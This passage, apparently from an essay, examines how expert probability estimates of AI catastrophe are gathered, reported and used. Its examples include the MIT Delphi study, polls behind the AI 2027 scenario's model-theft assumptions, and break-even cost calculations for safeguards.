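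The figure of a trillion overstates the problem, because only 1% of the questions in this example are about rare events. Organisers could test a forecaster on rare events alone. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If she is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them happens (1 − 0.99^300), so if none does, her estimates are probably too high. This test could catch someone who habitually gives a 1% chance to one-in-a-million risks. But we would still have to guess whether she makes the same mistake about extinction, since there aren't 300 comparable events to ask about.

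Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters lean towards high numbers. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. This distorts estimates less than it seems to, because someone torn between 0.01% and 1% who reports the average, about 0.5%, isn't exaggerating. She would need that average to calculate an expected loss.

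Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that governments owe people reasons they could accept for limiting their freedom, especially when the limits harm some people more than others. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, it has to explain this to the people who would have used them, and telling them that some experts put the risk at 10% is a poor explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

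Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. If someone has correctly predicted several AI milestones, that is evidence about her next prediction. But a forecast is useful only if the milestone matters. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, as measured by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that estimate, but think officials can learn very little from exam results. They would rather see forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI.

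### Replies

An official who does nothing about a risk is also acting on an estimate, namely that the risk is too small to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the original essay, Englander asks how they can be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but adds that the policies should also work if the risk is high.

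It is harder to find a measure that is both useful if catastrophe is very unlikely and sufficient if it is likely than to find one that meets either condition alone. Better protection against the theft of AI models does some good even if catastrophe is very unlikely, because it also stops ordinary industrial espionage, but it may not be enough if catastrophe is likely.

Explicit numbers also reveal disagreements that are hidden when people use only words. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve the term for an estimate about a thousand times smaller. The story does show, as they intend, that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, her listeners would not have known that she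 put the chance as high as 15%.

Some critics would replace the headline probability with a close look at how a disaster might happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes this view, though it accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI. Its two writers, who spent years on environmental debates, expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit, which is itself a forecast from a base rate. A good elicitation can also help these critics if the organisers publish the experts' reasons. Even if SaferAI's ransomware totals are badly wrong, a company can still use the experts' arguments about each step of an attack to decide what to defend.

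It is hard to tell how often forecasts change decisions. In an online debate about whether forecasting deserves its funding, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on increasingly capable models and advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, and the institute has shared them mainly with its funders, so the public can't verify these claims.

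The 2022 tournament may have influenced one funder's decision. Participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and the organisers found that those scores did little to settle arguments about risk. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Its public write-up cites the tournament, but the claim that the tournament helped prompt the invitation rests on what people told the institute. Neither the citation nor these accounts show that the money was well spent.

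### How a caveat disappears

Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote to the MIT Delphi study that their percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a descriptive reference level for comparing risks, and add that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk above or below that level.

| | In the study | In the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The percentages | Averages of the panel's beliefs | The chance of catastrophe "unless something changes" |
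| The 10% level | A reference level in a footnote, but "intolerable" in the discussion | A level that nuclear power or aviation would treat as intolerable |
| The scenario | Existing practices continue, with no new measures specific to AI | Nobody acts to reduce the risk |
| The panel | Specialists who may be less well calibrated than forecasters and more worried than their colleagues | International experts on AI risk |

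The second column comes from the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), in which one of the study's leaders describes the findings as a call to arms. Saeri and colleagues had already left the caveat out of their abstract and ended the study with a call for urgent action.

The university's arithmetic is sound, because if one risk has a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of some catastrophe is at least 10%. The comparison with aviation is weaker, because engineers can use tests and accident records to estimate how often aircraft parts fail. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's judgements are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting websites. A difference that large could reduce 21.5% to about 2%. The university also names governance failure among the experts' top priorities, although it was not among the five most severe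 risks or the five that most concerned the panel.

Readers tend to give these estimates more authority than they have. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people come across, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. People naturally assume that an AI expert's number does too. An expert can add a caveat but can't make others repeat it, and the number fits more easily into a headline than the caveat does. According to Harford, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of doom was "not unreasonable", and also that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

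Organisers can make a caveat harder to remove by putting it in the same sentence as the number. "Specialists who chose to rate this risk gave it an average chance of 21.5%, assuming no new safeguards" is still short enough to quote.

### From two workshop polls to a scenario

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals the most advanced American AI model in early 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the scenario's security assumptions, some of which draw on anonymous polls of security professionals.

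At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 people responded to three statements. Two concerned SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by RAND. An AI company at SL5 could withstand a top-priority operation with about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion, run by one of the world's most capable states.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a leading AI model from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
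| No AI company will achieve SL5 without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, SL5 would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 78% is the share of the group who agreed with the first statement (21 people), not the probability of theft. Someone who thought theft was 55% likely and someone who was certain of it would both have agreed. The statement also didn't mention China or 2027, so the thief and the date in the story must have come from somewhere else.

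The second poll took place online in January 2025, and this time about ten people gave probabilities.

| Question | Poll result | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals a leading US model in 2027, will the government find out within a month? | 46.9% | Yes |
| Will the Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading US project reaches SL5 around the end of 2027 |
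| If the government learns that China has stolen a model with top hacking scores, will it intervene to bring security up to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | It takes about 12 months |
| Will 200 top researchers on a US government project include a spy or someone under coercion? | 51% | One remains until August 2027 |

Dean raised the first two answers because the story already assumes fast progress and a closely involved government. This reason is fair, and Dean discloses it. But a scenario needs a single outcome for each event, and in this one, two events that respondents thought slightly unlikely both happen. If the two events were independent, the chance of both happening, even after a theft, would be only about 19% (0.469 × 0.415).

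Readers can check the wording, the counts from the first poll and the adjustments that Dean describes, but not the respondents' expertise or how much the ten or so people in the second poll disagreed, because the original data are unpublished. The first three results in the table above appear only in footnotes, and Dean's list of results from that poll omits them, so readers cannot tell how many other questions there were. The number of answers is also unclear, because Dean reports both ten participants and a response rate of 90%.

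An AI company could still reasonably use the first poll. If most security professionals at a workshop expect a state to steal a leading model before 2030, the company has a reason to inspect its defences, whether the theft would come in 2027 or 2029. An official whose decision depended on which year it would be would need much better evidence.

### When does a disagreement matter?

We can often tell how accurate an estimate needs to be before asking anyone for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and completely removes the risk of an attack that would cost $1 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the attack is above this level:

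> break-even probability = cost of safeguard / loss it would prevent = $1 million / $1 billion = 0.1%

| Estimated chance of attack | Expected loss | Is the safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | No |
| 1% | $10 million | Yes |
| 10% | $100 million | Yes |

A disagreement between groups matters for a decision when the break-even probability, at which the options are equally good, lies between their estimates. Suppose the break-even probability is 0.1%. If developers say 1% and security practitioners say 10%, both groups should make the same choice despite disagreeing tenfold. If developers say 0.01% and practitioners say 1%, the choice depends on which group we believe. Organisers who work out the break-even probability first can avoid spending weeks on a dispute that wouldn't change the decision.

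Resolving a disagreement may cost more than it is worth, even when the disagreement matters. If an official thinks the groups who said 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average chance is about 0.5%, so she should buy the safeguard. The safeguard is worth buying as long as she gives the more worried group at least a one-in-eleven chance of being right. Research that showed for certain which group was right would have a 50% chance of saving her from a purchase that loses $900,000 on average, so she should pay at most $450,000 for it.

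A higher cost changes which disagreements matter. At $100 million, the same safeguard breaks even at a 10% chance, so an official would care a lot whether the true chance was 1% or 20%. Officials also have the strongest duty to justify a rule in this case, since people who have to pay $100 million will want to know where the 20% came from.

People who agree about the probability can still make different choices. Véliz told The Irish Times that those who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. If an AI company would bear only $50 million of the billion-dollar loss, and its customers and the public would bear the rest, the company would break even on the $1 million safeguard at a 2% chance of attack. If everyone agreed the chance was 1%, the public would want the safeguard, but the company wouldn't buy it. Another survey of experts can't resolve that conflict,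 but a law that makes the company pay for the damage might.

Few safeguards remove a whole risk. If this one removes a tenth of it, the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it makes the risk worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no probability would justify it. Experts therefore need to estimate both how likely the attack is and how much a safeguard would change the risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel which measures would work, so their percentages can't show that any particular measure is worth its cost.

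The estimate also has to describe the risk without the safeguard. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that we would certainly manage to deflect. The chance of an impact is close to zero only because of the planned deflection, so canceling the deflection would be a mistake. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same ambiguity unless forecasters are told which precautions to assume.

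The calculation stops being useful for human extinction. If we value the loss at $1,000 trillion, a $1 million safeguard breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and no panel can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. Almost any proposal would pass, including proposals that contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. An official choosing between such proposals would learn more from asking which would work, and what other effects they would have, than from another estimate of the chance of extinction.
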